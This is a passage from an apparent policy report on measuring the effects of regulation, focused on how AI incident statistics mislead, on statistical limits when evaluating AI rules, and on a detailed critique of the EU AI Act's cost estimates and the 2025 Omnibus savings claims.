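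The claims have since grown much larger. American Action Forum's *The 2026 Unified Agenda* counted roughly $1.1 trillion in net savings for fiscal year 2026 so far, much of it from a single rule. In October 2026, EPA alone claimed more than $1.6 trillion in savings, according to WMAL's *EPA Says It Saved $1.6 Trillion in Deregulation* (2026). OIRA had credited the agency with only $485 million for fiscal year 2025.

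OMB has stopped publishing its reports to Congress on both the costs and benefits of federal rules. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Plan needs a regulatory plan*, the latest report is an incomplete draft for fiscal year 2023.

### When analysis changed the rule

Impact assessments sometimes overturn a government's plans rather than justify them, and the best example is leaded petrol. The Reagan administration took office in 1981 intending to scrap a rule on cutting the lead in petrol. EPA's analysis then found that lead did far more harm than officials had thought, largely by raising adults' blood pressure. Tightening the rule would cost less than $2 billion and bring net benefits of $4 billion to $20 billion over four years. Hahn and Tetlock quote Christopher DeMuth, who ran the review at OMB, as saying the analysis "persuaded everyone". The administration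 adopted a much stricter rule than the one it had inherited.

Harrington and Morgenstern summarise 12 case studies of EPA rules. Every author credited the analysis with cutting the rule's cost, and five also credited it with raising the benefits. Most of the authors had worked on the rules or observed the process closely, and the sample favoured prominent rules with large research budgets. Several authors told Morgenstern that analysis had seldom changed how the agency framed the problem. It helped settle details such as how strict a limit should be. Such details can be worth billions of dollars, but an analysis confined to them won't show whether a different kind of policy would have worked better.

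Statistical studies find less influence on decisions. The economist Scott Farrow looked at 69 proposed health and safety rules, of which OMB had rejected seven. The rejected rules cost only slightly more per life saved than the others, though with so few rejections, one unusual rule could have changed this result. Rules also did not become more cost-effective between proposal and adoption.

Hahn and Tetlock found that, by the agencies' own estimates, 14 of 95 major American rules from 1995 to 2005 had costs greater than their benefits, by a total of about $2.8 billion a year. An agency that wrote its analyses purely to justify its rules would be unlikely to have published those numbers. The agencies still issued the rules, in some cases perhaps because Congress required them to.

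Studies of published rules miss any proposal that an agency abandoned because it expected the proposal to fail an impact assessment. Hahn and Tetlock think deterring such proposals could be the most important effect of requiring an assessment, but nobody has measured it.

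## Why the effects of AI rules are hard to measure

Studies of older rules could usually start from existing counts, such as tons of sulphur dioxide or rear-end crashes. An AI regulator often has no such count. It may not know how many people use a system, how often the system harms them, or what companies would have done without the rule. The regulator can therefore choose what to measure, and that choice can determine whether its rule appears to work.

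### When reporting changes the count

Suppose AI systems cause 100 incidents in the year before a rule takes effect, and people report 10 percent of them. The rule reduces incidents to 80 the next year. But it also makes companies report more, so the reported share rises to 50 percent and recorded incidents rise from 10 to 40. The regulator can estimate the true totals and announce a 20 percent fall in harm, or announce that it now uncovers four times as many incidents. An opponent can use the same records to argue that harm has quadrupled.

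The error can also make the regulator look more successful than it is. If incidents return to 100 in the third year but companies report only 20 percent of them, the record contains 20 incidents, half as many as the year before.

*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which recorded 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and treats the increase as an acceleration of harm. It also argues that these figures are far too low, because companies have commercial reasons to stay quiet and the law requires reports only of very serious events. If so, a change in companies' incentives or in the law could change the count even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

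The number of recorded AI incidents also depends on how an incident is defined. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the public AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on news reports, covers events in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. Another repository includes events that could cause harm, while recent laws tend to use narrower categories. Legal duties to report incidents are also often weak. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 19 of 27 reporting provisions set no consequence for failing to report a serious incident.

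Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check news-based counts of AI incidents. California requires companies testing these cars to report collisions within ten days and to disclose the miles driven. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the state's collision reports with the news-based AI Incident Database month by month from 2019 to early 2025. The correlation was only 0.12, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

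In October 2023, the robotaxi company Cruise paused its operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions then fell to almost zero in the state's records. But the news-based data showed slightly more incidents in the six months after the pause than in the six months before, because the press covered the story so heavily. Although the increase was not statistically significant, anyone relying on that data would have missed the drop in collisions.

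A count can also rise simply because more people use a technology. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when Americans sought support from them about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The estimates combine user numbers with figures OpenAI published about ChatGPT, on the assumption that other chatbots behave similarly.

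| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a poor response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share of conversations with a poor response | 60% | 33% |

Database entries grew sixfold and poor responses grew by two-thirds, but the share of conversations that went badly fell by 44 percent. The share is better for judging whether chatbots became safer, and the total for estimating how many people may need help. A regulator that had not committed to a measure in advance could pick whichever suited it. The estimates are also rough. After allowing for plausible errors, the researchers estimated a 59 percent chance that use grew while harm per conversation fell.

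Proportions can also be misleading. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts news reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. A theme's share can fall while its incidents increase, if coverage of other themes grows faster.

### What a quiet record can show

Some AI rules are meant to prevent catastrophes that have never happened. If none happens in the first few years of a rule, the regulator may be tempted to credit the rule.

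Suppose it watches ten developers for three years and none of them causes a catastrophe. That is 30 developer-years of observation. If every developer has the same probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in any year, and each developer-year is independent of the others, the probability of a clean record is (1 − *p*)³⁰. The 95 percent upper limit on the risk is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

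(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

The record is therefore compatible with a yearly risk of almost 10 percent per developer. At that level, the chance that at least one of the ten causes a catastrophe would be 63 percent each year. The true risk may be far smaller, but three years without a catastrophe are too few to establish that. Lowering the upper limit to 1 percent would take about 30 years without a catastrophe at any of the ten developers.

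The calculation assumes that developers fail independently of one another, which is generous because they use similar methods, and a weakness in one company's model may exist in the others. If all ten always succeeded or failed together, the regulator would have only three independent observations, and the upper limit would be 63 percent per developer. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, describes a similar problem with ordinary incidents, many of which can come from one product. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant for three years, during which developers will have replaced their models several times.

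Showing that a rule reduced the risk of catastrophe is even harder. Suppose ten developers each have a 2 percent yearly risk of causing a catastrophe without the rule and a 1 percent risk with it. The chance of three years without a catastrophe would be 55 percent if the rule did nothing and 74 percent if it halved the risk. A clean record should therefore make us only slightly more confident that the rule works. Near misses are more common and would provide more data, but counting them depends even more on companies' willingness to report them.

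### The missing comparison group

The American car-safety regulator could compare cars that had a new brake light with cars that did not. To make a similar comparison, an AI regulator needs people or companies unaffected by its rule, and there may be none if a few global companies serve everybody.

Suppose an EU rule leads a chatbot developer to add a safeguard, which it applies worldwide because one version is cheaper to maintain. Harmful responses fall from 100 to 60 per million conversations in both Europe and the United States. Difference-in-differences, a common method, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the regulated group. Here it gives an effect of zero, although the rule prevented 40 percent of harmful responses in both places.

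It is unclear how often companies change their products worldwide in response to EU rules. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reports on a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies, in which nearly half of those that mentioned the AI Act had headquarters outside the EU. However, a company can mention the Act without changing its products. According to the article, some companies have responded to EU rules by changing only their European services, which makes it possible to compare those services with the ones they offer elsewhere.

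A company's policy can create a similar opportunity. In October 2024, LinkedIn restricted the use of its Hong Kong members' data for training AI. *The Efficiency Costs of Information Assurance in AI-Enabled Labor Markets* (2025) compared companies in Hong Kong with companies in Singapore for a year before and after. It found that workers were matched to jobs less well after the restriction, and that matching recovered when LinkedIn lifted it. The recovery makes coincidence less likely, but the study compares only two places, so anything else that affected just one of them could distort the result. It also measured the harm to employers but not any benefit to members' privacy.

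American election campaigns allow a larger comparison because each candidate runs in one state and state laws differ. Twenty-six states had passed laws by 2025 that banned deceptive AI-generated election material or required a label on it. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) used detection software to estimate how much AI-generated material 12,977 candidates had published since 2023. They then tested whether candidates used less of it after their state's law took effect, compared with earlier candidates in the same state and with candidates elsewhere in the same year.

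Gueorguieva and colleagues compared each state with its own past. They found no detectable difference in the use of AI-generated material overall, or among state and municipal candidates, but a small reduction among candidates for federal office. A simpler model in the same paper, which did not make this comparison, found that candidates subject to a ban used about 15 percent more AI-generated material than candidates with no such law. The choice of method could therefore make a modest success look like a failure. The researchers caution that even their preferred comparison is not evidence that the laws changed anyone's behaviour.

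This is probably the best-designed comparison so far, but it measured more than the laws cover. The laws cover deceptive material, while the study counted all AI-generated material, including harmless text that a candidate had asked a chatbot to write. A law could therefore eliminate every deceptive fake and barely change the total. The image detector also wrongly flagged about a tenth of the real images in a test on 340 images, half of them AI-generated. It flagged only 6.1 percent of campaign images, so many of the flagged ones may be real.

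Even with data from many countries, the result can depend on which ones the EU is compared with. Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, compared AI patent applications in 2021, the year the Commission proposed the AI Act, with the average for the previous five years. They found that applications grew by 98 percent in the EU and 79 percent in the United States, and they present this as evidence against the claim that EU rules suppress innovation. But applications grew by 102 percent in the rest of the world, slightly more than in the EU.

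Tomić and Dragičević also built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries whose earlier patent trend resembled the EU's. The EU did better than this mix in 2021, but the gap was well within the range they found when they repeated the analysis as if other countries had proposed the Act (p = 0.58). Because the comparison covers only one year, long before any company had to comply, it can't show whether the law helps or harms innovation.

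### The moving baseline

A regulator without a comparison group can compare harm before and after its rule, but this works only if little else changed, and AI products change within months. Mengesha and colleagues assumed, from OpenAI's figures, that ChatGPT responded poorly in about 60 percent of conversations about self-harm until July 2025. The share fell to 20 percent in August and September and 8 percent from October, as OpenAI introduced new models. A rule that took effect on 1 August would have appeared to cut poor responses by 87 percent within months, even if OpenAI would have introduced the same models without it.

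A before-and-after comparison can also make an effective rule look like a failure when the problem would have grown without it. If deepfake fraud would have risen from 100 cases to 200 as the tools improved, a rule that held it to 140 would have prevented 60 cases, but the comparison would show a 40 percent increase.

Abraham and colleagues compared the three months before and after each of 22 laws, company policies and other measures against deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images, video or audio of people. They adjusted for media attention and the availability of deepfake software. They detected no effect when the AI Act entered into force in August 2024. This is almost no evidence of whether the Act works, because its first prohibitions did not apply until February 2025, after the three months had ended.

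The clearest apparent success was a policy TikTok adopted in August 2020. But the database averaged only 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month around that time, so each three-month period would typically contain about one. That is too little data to support the researchers' conclusion that early action by platforms worked where broader laws and international agreements failed.

The choice of classification scheme can also change whether a risk counts as mitigated. In their study, the adjusted level of deepfake incidents stayed above its earlier average for 43 months after March 2022. One of the paper's two schemes labels this period "endemic mitigated" and the other "endemic unmitigated". The researchers chose the harsher label because nobody had shown that any measure had reduced the risk, but a regulator could cite the milder one.

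*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) expects the same problem with India's data protection law, because its main provisions take effect in 2026 and 2027, just as Indian companies adopt generative AI. It proposes comparing these companies with similar ones in countries where the technology spread but the rules stayed the same. This would help separate the law's effect from the technology's, provided that global companies did not extend their Indian practices to those countries.

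The EU has postponed the AI Act's main obligations for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about*. Nobody can measure the effects of these obligations yet. Some companies may already have changed their systems to meet the original date, so a review that used 2027 as its "before" period would miss those changes.

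### Activity and outcomes

Because harm is hard to measure, regulators may be tempted to count activity instead, such as guidance issued, companies signed up or fines imposed. Suppose the regulator of hiring software reports that all 10,000 companies have bought the required test and that it has fined 50 of them for late paperwork. Applicants are no better off if the companies ignore the test results. A low number of fines, like a low number of product recalls, can also mean either that there are few problems or that few are being found. The same is true of complaints, as New York City's figures for its law on hiring software illustrate.

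Much of the new research on AI rules also measures activity. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) credits countries with up to three government initiatives on each topic. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores whether a country has an oversight body with a clear mandate and whether its agencies coordinate. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examines references to the Act on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. These studies can show whether a government has the means to enforce a rule or whether developers have heard of it, but a country could get full marks in the first two studies without preventing any harm.

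Compliance is closer to the outcome, but it can be hard to interpret. Gueorguieva and colleagues reviewed 505 social media posts with images that their software had identified as AI-generated, and found no label on any of them. The missing labels don't prove that candidates broke the law, because the laws cover only deceptive material and most apply only in the last 30 to 120 days before an election.

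*Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) suggests assessing AI policies before outcomes are available by checking separately whether officials have recognised a harm and the people it affects, whether anyone tracks outcomes, and whether those people can complain and get a mistake corrected. If the results were combined, a government could make up for having no data on harm by publishing more strategies.

Researchers who do measure results tend to study effects on business, for which data already exist. The LinkedIn study used hiring data, and Tomić and Dragičević used patents. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* used share prices around the AI Act's proposal in April 2021, and found higher returns for companies that combined a larger EU presence with faster AI hiring. Share prices show which companies investors expected to do well, but not whether the public would be safer. According to the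 work on India's law, research confined to companies will miss harms to everyone else.

For harms that are very common or too private for people to report, Mengesha and colleagues recommend population surveys and data from the companies that run the systems. For example, a regulator could put the same questions every year to a random sample of job applicants, including those its rule does not cover. The results would not depend on how many people complained or how many companies filed reports. But surveys have limits too, because an applicant whom software wrongly rejected may never learn that software made the decision.

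## What AI regulators have claimed about their own rules

The European Commission's 2021 cost estimates for the AI Act and its 2025 savings estimates are both forecasts, because the Act's main obligations had not taken effect when either set was made. The savings estimates also depend heavily on the 2021 cost estimates.

### The 2021 assessment

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021) rejected the first draft of the impact assessment after a meeting in December 2020. The draft compared the legal form of the options but gave too little detail about what each would require. The Board wanted to know why the department had picked the four practices to ban, and on what basis it classed some AI systems as high-risk. It also could not tell how large the costs for those systems would be, or whether those costs would keep small companies out of the market. It asked the department to explain what would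 count as success.

The department resubmitted the assessment in February 2021, and this time the Board approved it, which let the proposal go ahead. The Board saw significant improvements but found that the assessment still did not justify its cost figures or give their sources.

The draft that the Board approved estimated that meeting the requirements for one high-risk system would cost a company €6,000 to €7,000 at the start and €5,000 to €8,000 in recurring costs, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance. Its table of benefits contained no amounts. The draft called the reduction in risks to safety and fundamental rights "not quantifiable". It said the value of greater trust and wider use of AI could in theory be calculated, but only with far more data or a large number of assumptions.

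The European Commission estimated the total cost by assuming that 5 to 15 percent of AI applications would be high-risk. It arrived at €100 million to €500 million for compliance, plus about €100 million for verification. Its 2021 summary gave the compliance estimate as a cost by 2025, which could mean a yearly amount or a running total. In 2025 the Commission treated it as yearly.

### The dispute over the total

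Critics soon published a much higher cost estimate. According to Tech Monitor, the Center for Data Innovation, part of the pro-industry American think tank ITIF, estimated that the Act would cost EU businesses €31 billion by 2025. Researchers at the think tank CEPS, who had led the outside study behind most of the Commission's figures, objected that the Center had misused their work.

CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) explains the error. The study had estimated that compliance would add 17 percent to spending on a high-risk AI system if its maker met none of the requirements already. The Center apparently applied that percentage to all European spending on AI, although the study assumed that only 10 percent of systems would bear the cost. Correcting this reduces the €31 billion to about €3 billion over five years, or roughly €600 million a year. The cost would be lower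 still if companies already do some of what the Act requires, such as checking that their systems are accurate. CEPS had an interest in defending its own study, but its argument on this point is sound.

The share of high-risk systems was harder to settle. Axel Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, noted that the sectors in question made up as much as 35 percent of the European economy and asked whether the Commission's 10 percent was right. CEPS had already responded to the 35 percent figure when the Center used it, pointing out that the Act covers specific uses of AI, not whole sectors. In education, for example, it covers systems that assess students or help decide who gets a place. So 35 percent is far too high, but this doesn't show that 10 percent is correct, and CEPS accepted that other researchers could reasonably challenge the 10 percent estimate.

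The two sides also disagreed about quality management systems, the internal procedures a company uses to keep its products up to standard. CEPS estimated that a new one would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff explain that they left this cost out because most companies that make AI already have such a system, so including it would be misleading. That is a reasonable assumption for an established manufacturer. But for a start-up without one, the kind of company the Board had been worried about, the omitted set-up cost is 19 to 33 times the roughly €10,000 that the Commission later gave as its maximum compliance cost per company.

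Haataja and Bryson found that the Center had treated the outside study as the Commission's own assessment. This caused some of the confusion and led the Center to attribute to the Commission some costs that the Commission had chosen to exclude.

Both sides also argued only about compliance costs. The outside study calculated nothing else, according to a report published by the UK Government. This leaves out any costs that companies pass on to consumers, the effects of banning some systems, and any change in public trust.

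### Where the €429.5 million comes from

When the European Commission proposed amending the Act in November 2025, it still had no measurements to replace these estimates. It did no impact assessment of the amendments, but its staff described the expected effects in the *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). The staff acknowledged that no reliable calculation of the Act's compliance costs existed, because most of its obligations did not yet apply.

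Staff also acknowledged that some costs could be higher than the 2021 assessment suggested. Companies can show that they comply by following harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write. Those bodies had missed their August 2025 deadline, and without standards, each company has to work out for itself what the law requires. Many governments were also late in appointing the authorities that would enforce the Act.

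The Commission claimed that its amendments would save businesses up to €429.5 million a year. Savings for public authorities bring the total to about €433 million. The table shows the calculation behind each part of this total, and what happened to the related amendment when legislators adopted the package in 2026.

| Proposed change | Calculation | Claimed yearly saving | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|
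| Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff are AI-literate | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €222.75 million | Keeps a softer duty |
| Rules for high-risk systems start later | 34% of €200–600 million | €68–204 million | Delays them to fixed dates |
| Mid-sized companies get simpler paperwork | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | €2.5 million | Includes the change |
| Companies need not register systems they consider exempt from the high-risk rules | 1,485 companies × €100 | €148,500 | Keeps a shorter registration |
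| The Commission's AI Office takes over some national supervision | 62 fewer officials × €60,000 | €3.7 million | Includes the change, with revised scope |

More than half of the €429.5 million comes from the literacy duty, which required companies to ensure that employees who work with AI understand it well enough. The Parliament and the Council added this duty during negotiations, so the 2021 assessment did not cover it. In 2025, Commission staff counted 1.65 million EU companies with at least ten employees, 13.5 percent of which use AI. They assumed that the duty costs each company that uses AI up to €1,000 a year more than it would spend on training anyway.

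The number of companies comes from official statistics, but the €1,000 is a guess. The main evidence on cost was a two-week survey of companies that had volunteered to follow parts of the Act early, and it drew 44 responses. Of the respondents, 36 percent put the extra cost of the literacy duty at up to €10,000 a year, 17 percent at €10,000 to €50,000, and 11 percent at more than €50,000. The average is about €17,000 if we take the middle of each range, count the top group at €100,000, and count everyone else at zero.

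Staff had good reasons to choose a lower figure, since almost half of the respondents had more than 750 employees and large companies have more people to train. But the document doesn't explain how staff got from the survey to €1,000. At €500 per company, the saving would be €111 million, and at €3,000 it would be €668 million.

The saving from the delay relies on the same survey. Staff estimated that compliance would cost 34 percent more without harmonised standards, and applied this to the 2021 totals. A fifth of respondents had expected their costs to rise by more than 80 percent, 13 percent expected a rise of 50 to 80 percent, and 27 percent expected 20 to 50 percent. The other 40 percent gave no figure. The document does not show how staff got from these answers to 34 percent, but the arithmetic works if the companies that gave no figure count as expecting no increase:

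0.20 × 80 + 0.133 × 65 + 0.267 × 35 + 0.40 × 0 ≈ 34

Leaving those companies out would raise the average increase to 57 percent and the saving to between €113 million and €340 million. The sample was also tiny. There were 44 responses in all, so the percentages are possible only if 15 or 30 companies answered this question.

In both cases, staff used a lower figure than the survey could have supported, which counts against the suspicion that they picked the largest one available. They also reused the 2021 cost estimates. If the Center for Data Innovation had been right about the Act's cost, delaying it would have saved far more than the Commission claimed.

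An error in the paperwork estimate went the other way, overstating the saving for small mid-caps, which are companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business. Staff started with 38,000 of them and assumed that 41 percent use AI, that a third of those also develop it, and that the high-risk rules cover a tenth of the developers. These assumptions give about 520 companies, but the document uses 1,250, which is roughly what the calculation gives without the 41 percent. Correcting the count reduces the estimated saving from €2.5 million to about €1 million.

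The error hardly affects the total, but Eunews (2025) reported a much larger figure for this kind of relief, saying that measures for smaller companies, including simpler technical documentation, would save at least €225 million a year. The staff document puts the saving from simpler documentation at €2.5 million. The sum reaches €225 million only if it includes savings from the literacy duty, which applied to companies of every size. The reported figure was also described as "at least" €225 million, when the original wording was "up to".

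### A delay counted as a yearly saving

European Commission staff listed the saving from the delay as recurring, although the delay is temporary. This inflated the figure that the Commission used to promote its wider package of changes to digital laws. The Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) put the package's savings for businesses at up to €5 billion by 2029.

The exact total in the staff document is €5.05 billion. This is the one-off savings from all the measures plus three years of annual savings, assuming the changes would apply from early 2027. The total therefore includes the upper estimate of €204 million for the AI Act delay three times, once each for 2027, 2028 and 2029.

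Under the proposal, however, the high-risk rules would start by December 2027 for AI in sensitive uses and by August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The extra cost that the delay was meant to avoid will have disappeared if standards exist by then, and companies will have to pay it if they don't. By the document's own reasoning, the delay should therefore save nothing in 2029 and much less than €204 million in 2028.

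### Whether anyone counted the lost benefits

Staff discussed what the public might lose but did not put a monetary value on it, so the €429.5 million is a cost saving, not a net benefit. They expected the delay to postpone some of the Act's protection of fundamental rights and, to a small extent, its benefits to society, but not to change safety. They considered the postponement proportionate because applying the rules on time could be unworkable or extremely costly.

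The European Commission's account of fundamental rights was also inconsistent. In the explanatory memorandum to the proposal, the Commission wrote that it did not expect the amendments to change the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because they left the Act's scope and substantive requirements alone. That overlooks the delay, which Commission staff, in their document of the same date, thought could postpone protection of those rights.

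The 2021 assessment estimated the Act's costs in euros but not its benefits, so anyone who later removes part of the Act can claim a saving in euros without having a figure for the benefits lost. The American accounts of deregulation also leave out lost benefits.

Staff could have calculated a switching value without pricing every benefit. Suppose the delay's only harm is that faulty software wrongly rejects more job applicants, each of whom loses €5,000, as in the earlier example. The delay would then save more than it cost unless it caused at least 13,600 extra wrongful rejections a year on the lower estimate of the saving, or 40,800 on the upper one. Nobody knows how many it would cause, but legislators could have debated whether such numbers were plausible.

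The same calculation gives a very low threshold for the registration duty. A company can decide that the high-risk rules do not apply to its AI system if the system operates in a high-risk area but does only narrow or preparatory tasks. The Act still requires the company to register the system in a public EU database. The Commission proposed dropping this requirement, which would save each company about €100.

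EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, objects that without registration, enforcement authorities would not necessarily know which companies had exempted themselves. The €100 cost of registration per company equals just over three hours of a public official's work at the €30 an hour that staff assumed. Registration would justify its cost if it saved an inspector that much time per company, even before counting any benefit to the public.

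### What survived in the adopted law

The European Parliament (2026) adopted the final text of the amendments on 16 June 2026. The Council adopted it on 29 June, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules were due to apply.

The Commission calculated its largest claimed saving, €222.75 million, on the assumption that companies' AI literacy duty would disappear. That estimate no longer holds in full, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) still requires companies to take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, although they do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

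Some saving may remain, because the new wording rules out the strictest reading of the duty and the Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply. In the survey, 54 percent of respondents reported extra costs because they were unsure what the old duty required, but the Commission's figure cannot show how much of that cost will go away. Without the literacy saving, the upper estimate for businesses falls from €429.5 million to about €207 million a year, nearly all of it from the delay.

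Legislators also kept the registration duty, which they considered crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but they shortened the form. According to EDRi, companies no longer have to list the countries where they sell the system or explain publicly why they consider it exempt. Only part of the €148,500 can therefore remain, and the database will be less useful to outsiders checking companies' decisions.

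The Commission had wanted the high-risk rules to start a set time after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, with a latest start date for each group of systems. Legislators kept the delay but made the latest dates the fixed start dates, so companies get the whole delay even if the standards arrive early.

A longer delay can also have permanent effects, because the high-risk rules do not apply to systems already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that first sells a system in November 2027 could keep selling the same model for years without meeting the requirements, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. EDRi warns that this gives companies a reason to release products before the deadline. For these systems, the staff document estimates neither the savings to companies nor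 the loss of protection, both of which could outlast the delay.

Legislators also made two changes that may be justified, but the Commission's savings figures, including the €429.5 million, do not cover their costs or benefits. They banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people who have not consented. They also moved AI in machinery out of the Act's main regime and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the separate law on machinery.

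### Were the changes technical?

The European Commission defended skipping an impact assessment by arguing that the amendments only made it easier to apply rules legislators had already agreed. In *Digital Omnibus* (2026), its reply to the EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and other groups, the Commission described the aim as reducing administrative burden while upholding fundamental rights. The committee broadly supported the proposal.

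But the European Parliamentary Research Service reports that the committee also thought a company's decision to exempt its own system should not remain internal. The EU's data protection authorities likewise supported the general aim but opposed both ending registration and the changes to the literacy duty. *A Digital Omnibus*, Skiotytė's study for the Parliament, separates administrative simplification from more substantive changes to safeguards and examines both in the Commission's package.

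The European Parliamentary Research Service notes that the Commission's own handbook also requires an assessment for proposals with major expected effects when the Commission can choose between policy options. An agreement between the EU institutions makes an assessment the general rule for proposals in the Commission's yearly work programme.

The Commission said there were no options worth comparing, but several emerged in the negotiations. Legislators could remove, keep or soften the literacy duty. They could abolish registration, keep it unchanged or shorten the form. They could apply the high-risk rules once standards were available or set fixed dates, as one technology industry association had suggested. On all three points, they chose a different option from the one the Commission had proposed. An impact assessment could have compared the costs and benefits of these options before the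 negotiations began.

Urgency is a better defence for not doing a full assessment. The standards were late, the high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, and legislators finished only days before the deadline. A full assessment might have made them miss it. The Commission also published its staff analysis with the proposal, although its 2026 rules for urgent cases allow a delay of up to three months.

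But the deadline justifies rushing only the delay. The literacy duty had applied since February 2025, and no deadline forced the Commission to remove it that autumn. Staff wrote that the duty was not achieving its objective, but their evidence was mainly companies' complaints about uncertainty and cost. They cited no study of whether employees had learned anything about AI. The Commission's principle is to evaluate a law before revising it, so the obvious first step would have been to review the duty.

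The Commission also had alternatives to the delay. EDRi argues that the Commission should have dealt with the late standards through guidance, support for companies and more resources for the authorities. Companies had asked for such help too, with 72 percent of those surveyed choosing a single platform for guidance and compliance tools as the most helpful thing the Commission could provide. This help might have come too slowly to solve the problem by August 2026, but an assessment could have estimated how much of the extra 34 percent it would remove.

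The evidence that staff did collect came mostly from those who bear the costs. EDRi complains that the Commission relied heavily on discussions with industry and did not properly use the Act's advisory forum. Consumer groups, trade unions and individuals also responded to the Commission's public call for evidence, and many warned against weaker protection. But the staff document quantified only companies' answers, because only companies had been asked what the rules cost them.

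### Who will judge the Act next

The Commission will also carry out the official reviews of the Act. Article 112 of the law sets the timetable.

| Deadline | What the Commission must assess |
|---|---|
| Every year | Whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices |
| August 2028 | High-risk areas, transparency rules and supervision; the AI Office's powers and resources; voluntary codes of conduct; progress on standards for energy-efficient AI |
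| August 2029 | The Act as a whole, including the structure of enforcement |
| August 2031 | Enforcement during the first years |

Most of these reviews recur every three or four years. The Commission must take account of the views of the Parliament, the Council and other bodies, and the report on the whole Act must be public. But no outside body has to carry out a review or check the Commission's conclusions.

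The conflict of interest is clearest for the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The 2026 amendments gave it more AI systems to supervise and powers to inspect and fine companies. By August 2028, the Commission must judge whether its own office works well and needs more resources. It has already argued for more in the 2025 proposal, which called for 53 additional posts. The 2021 draft assessment included an estimate of five full-time staff at EU level. The comparison is not exact, because the Act now also covers general-purpose models and the amendments move work from national authorities to EU level.

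Article 112 also requires the Commission to pay specific attention in its reports to four subjects: the resources of national authorities, the penalties countries have imposed, the standards that exist, and the number of companies entering the market. All four can be counted, but none shows whether AI systems do less harm. The Commission must consider effects on health, safety and fundamental rights when it proposes amendments, but the article sets no method for measuring them. It does require the AI Office to develop an "objective and participative methodology" for evaluating risk levels, which will guide decisions about what belongs on the lists.

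Legislators delayed the start of the high-risk rules but did not change the dates in Article 112, so the reviewers will have much less data. By August 2029, rules for sensitive uses such as hiring would have been in force for three years, the minimum that the Commission's guidelines advise for an evaluation. They will now have been in force for 20 months. For AI in regulated products, the period has shrunk from two years to one, and the 2028 reports are due on the day the rules for those products take effect. The Commission will also need time to collect data and write the reports, so the period it can study will be shorter still.

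These reviews do not have to check the savings claimed in 2025. The European Commission said it would monitor the new provisions and that the regular evaluations of the Act would cover its efficiency, but it did not propose a separate test of the savings. Such a test would be difficult by 2029 because companies will never have complied with the high-risk rules on the original dates. The reviewers would have to estimate what complying on those dates would have cost, probably by asking companies again.

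The Commission is also carrying out a digital fitness check, a review of how its digital laws work together. It opened a public consultation on the day it proposed the amendments and closed it in March 2026. Staff plan to map how the laws affect important industries, then look for definitions, governance arrangements and other provisions that could fit together better.

The fitness check could reveal overlaps that a review of one law would miss. But the Commission has framed it largely around competitiveness and will use the results to decide where to propose further changes. If staff add up the costs of all the laws but not the benefits, they will repeat the imbalance in the 2025 figures on a larger scale. The check also comes too late to inform the first round of amendments.

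Under a separate 2026 Commission plan, each commissioner will screen the laws they are responsible for. For the AI Act, that would presumably be Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president whose department handled the 2025 amendments.

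## Independent review boards

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board approved the AI Act's impact assessment on the second attempt, though it still found the cost figures unjustified. Other boards' records look similar. Departments usually fix enough of what a board criticises to pass the second time, but boards' published grades don't measure whether the forecasts became more accurate. Governments can also proceed over a board's objections or without consulting it.

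### How a board works

When Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee began in 2009, it commented on impact assessments that departments had already published. It now gives its views earlier, according to its *15 Year Anniversary Review of the RPC* (2024). A department normally sends it an options assessment, an early form of impact assessment, while officials are still comparing policies. The committee aims to reply within 30 days. Its *Corporate Report* for 2024–25 gives an average of 24.5 days, with 83 percent of opinions on time.

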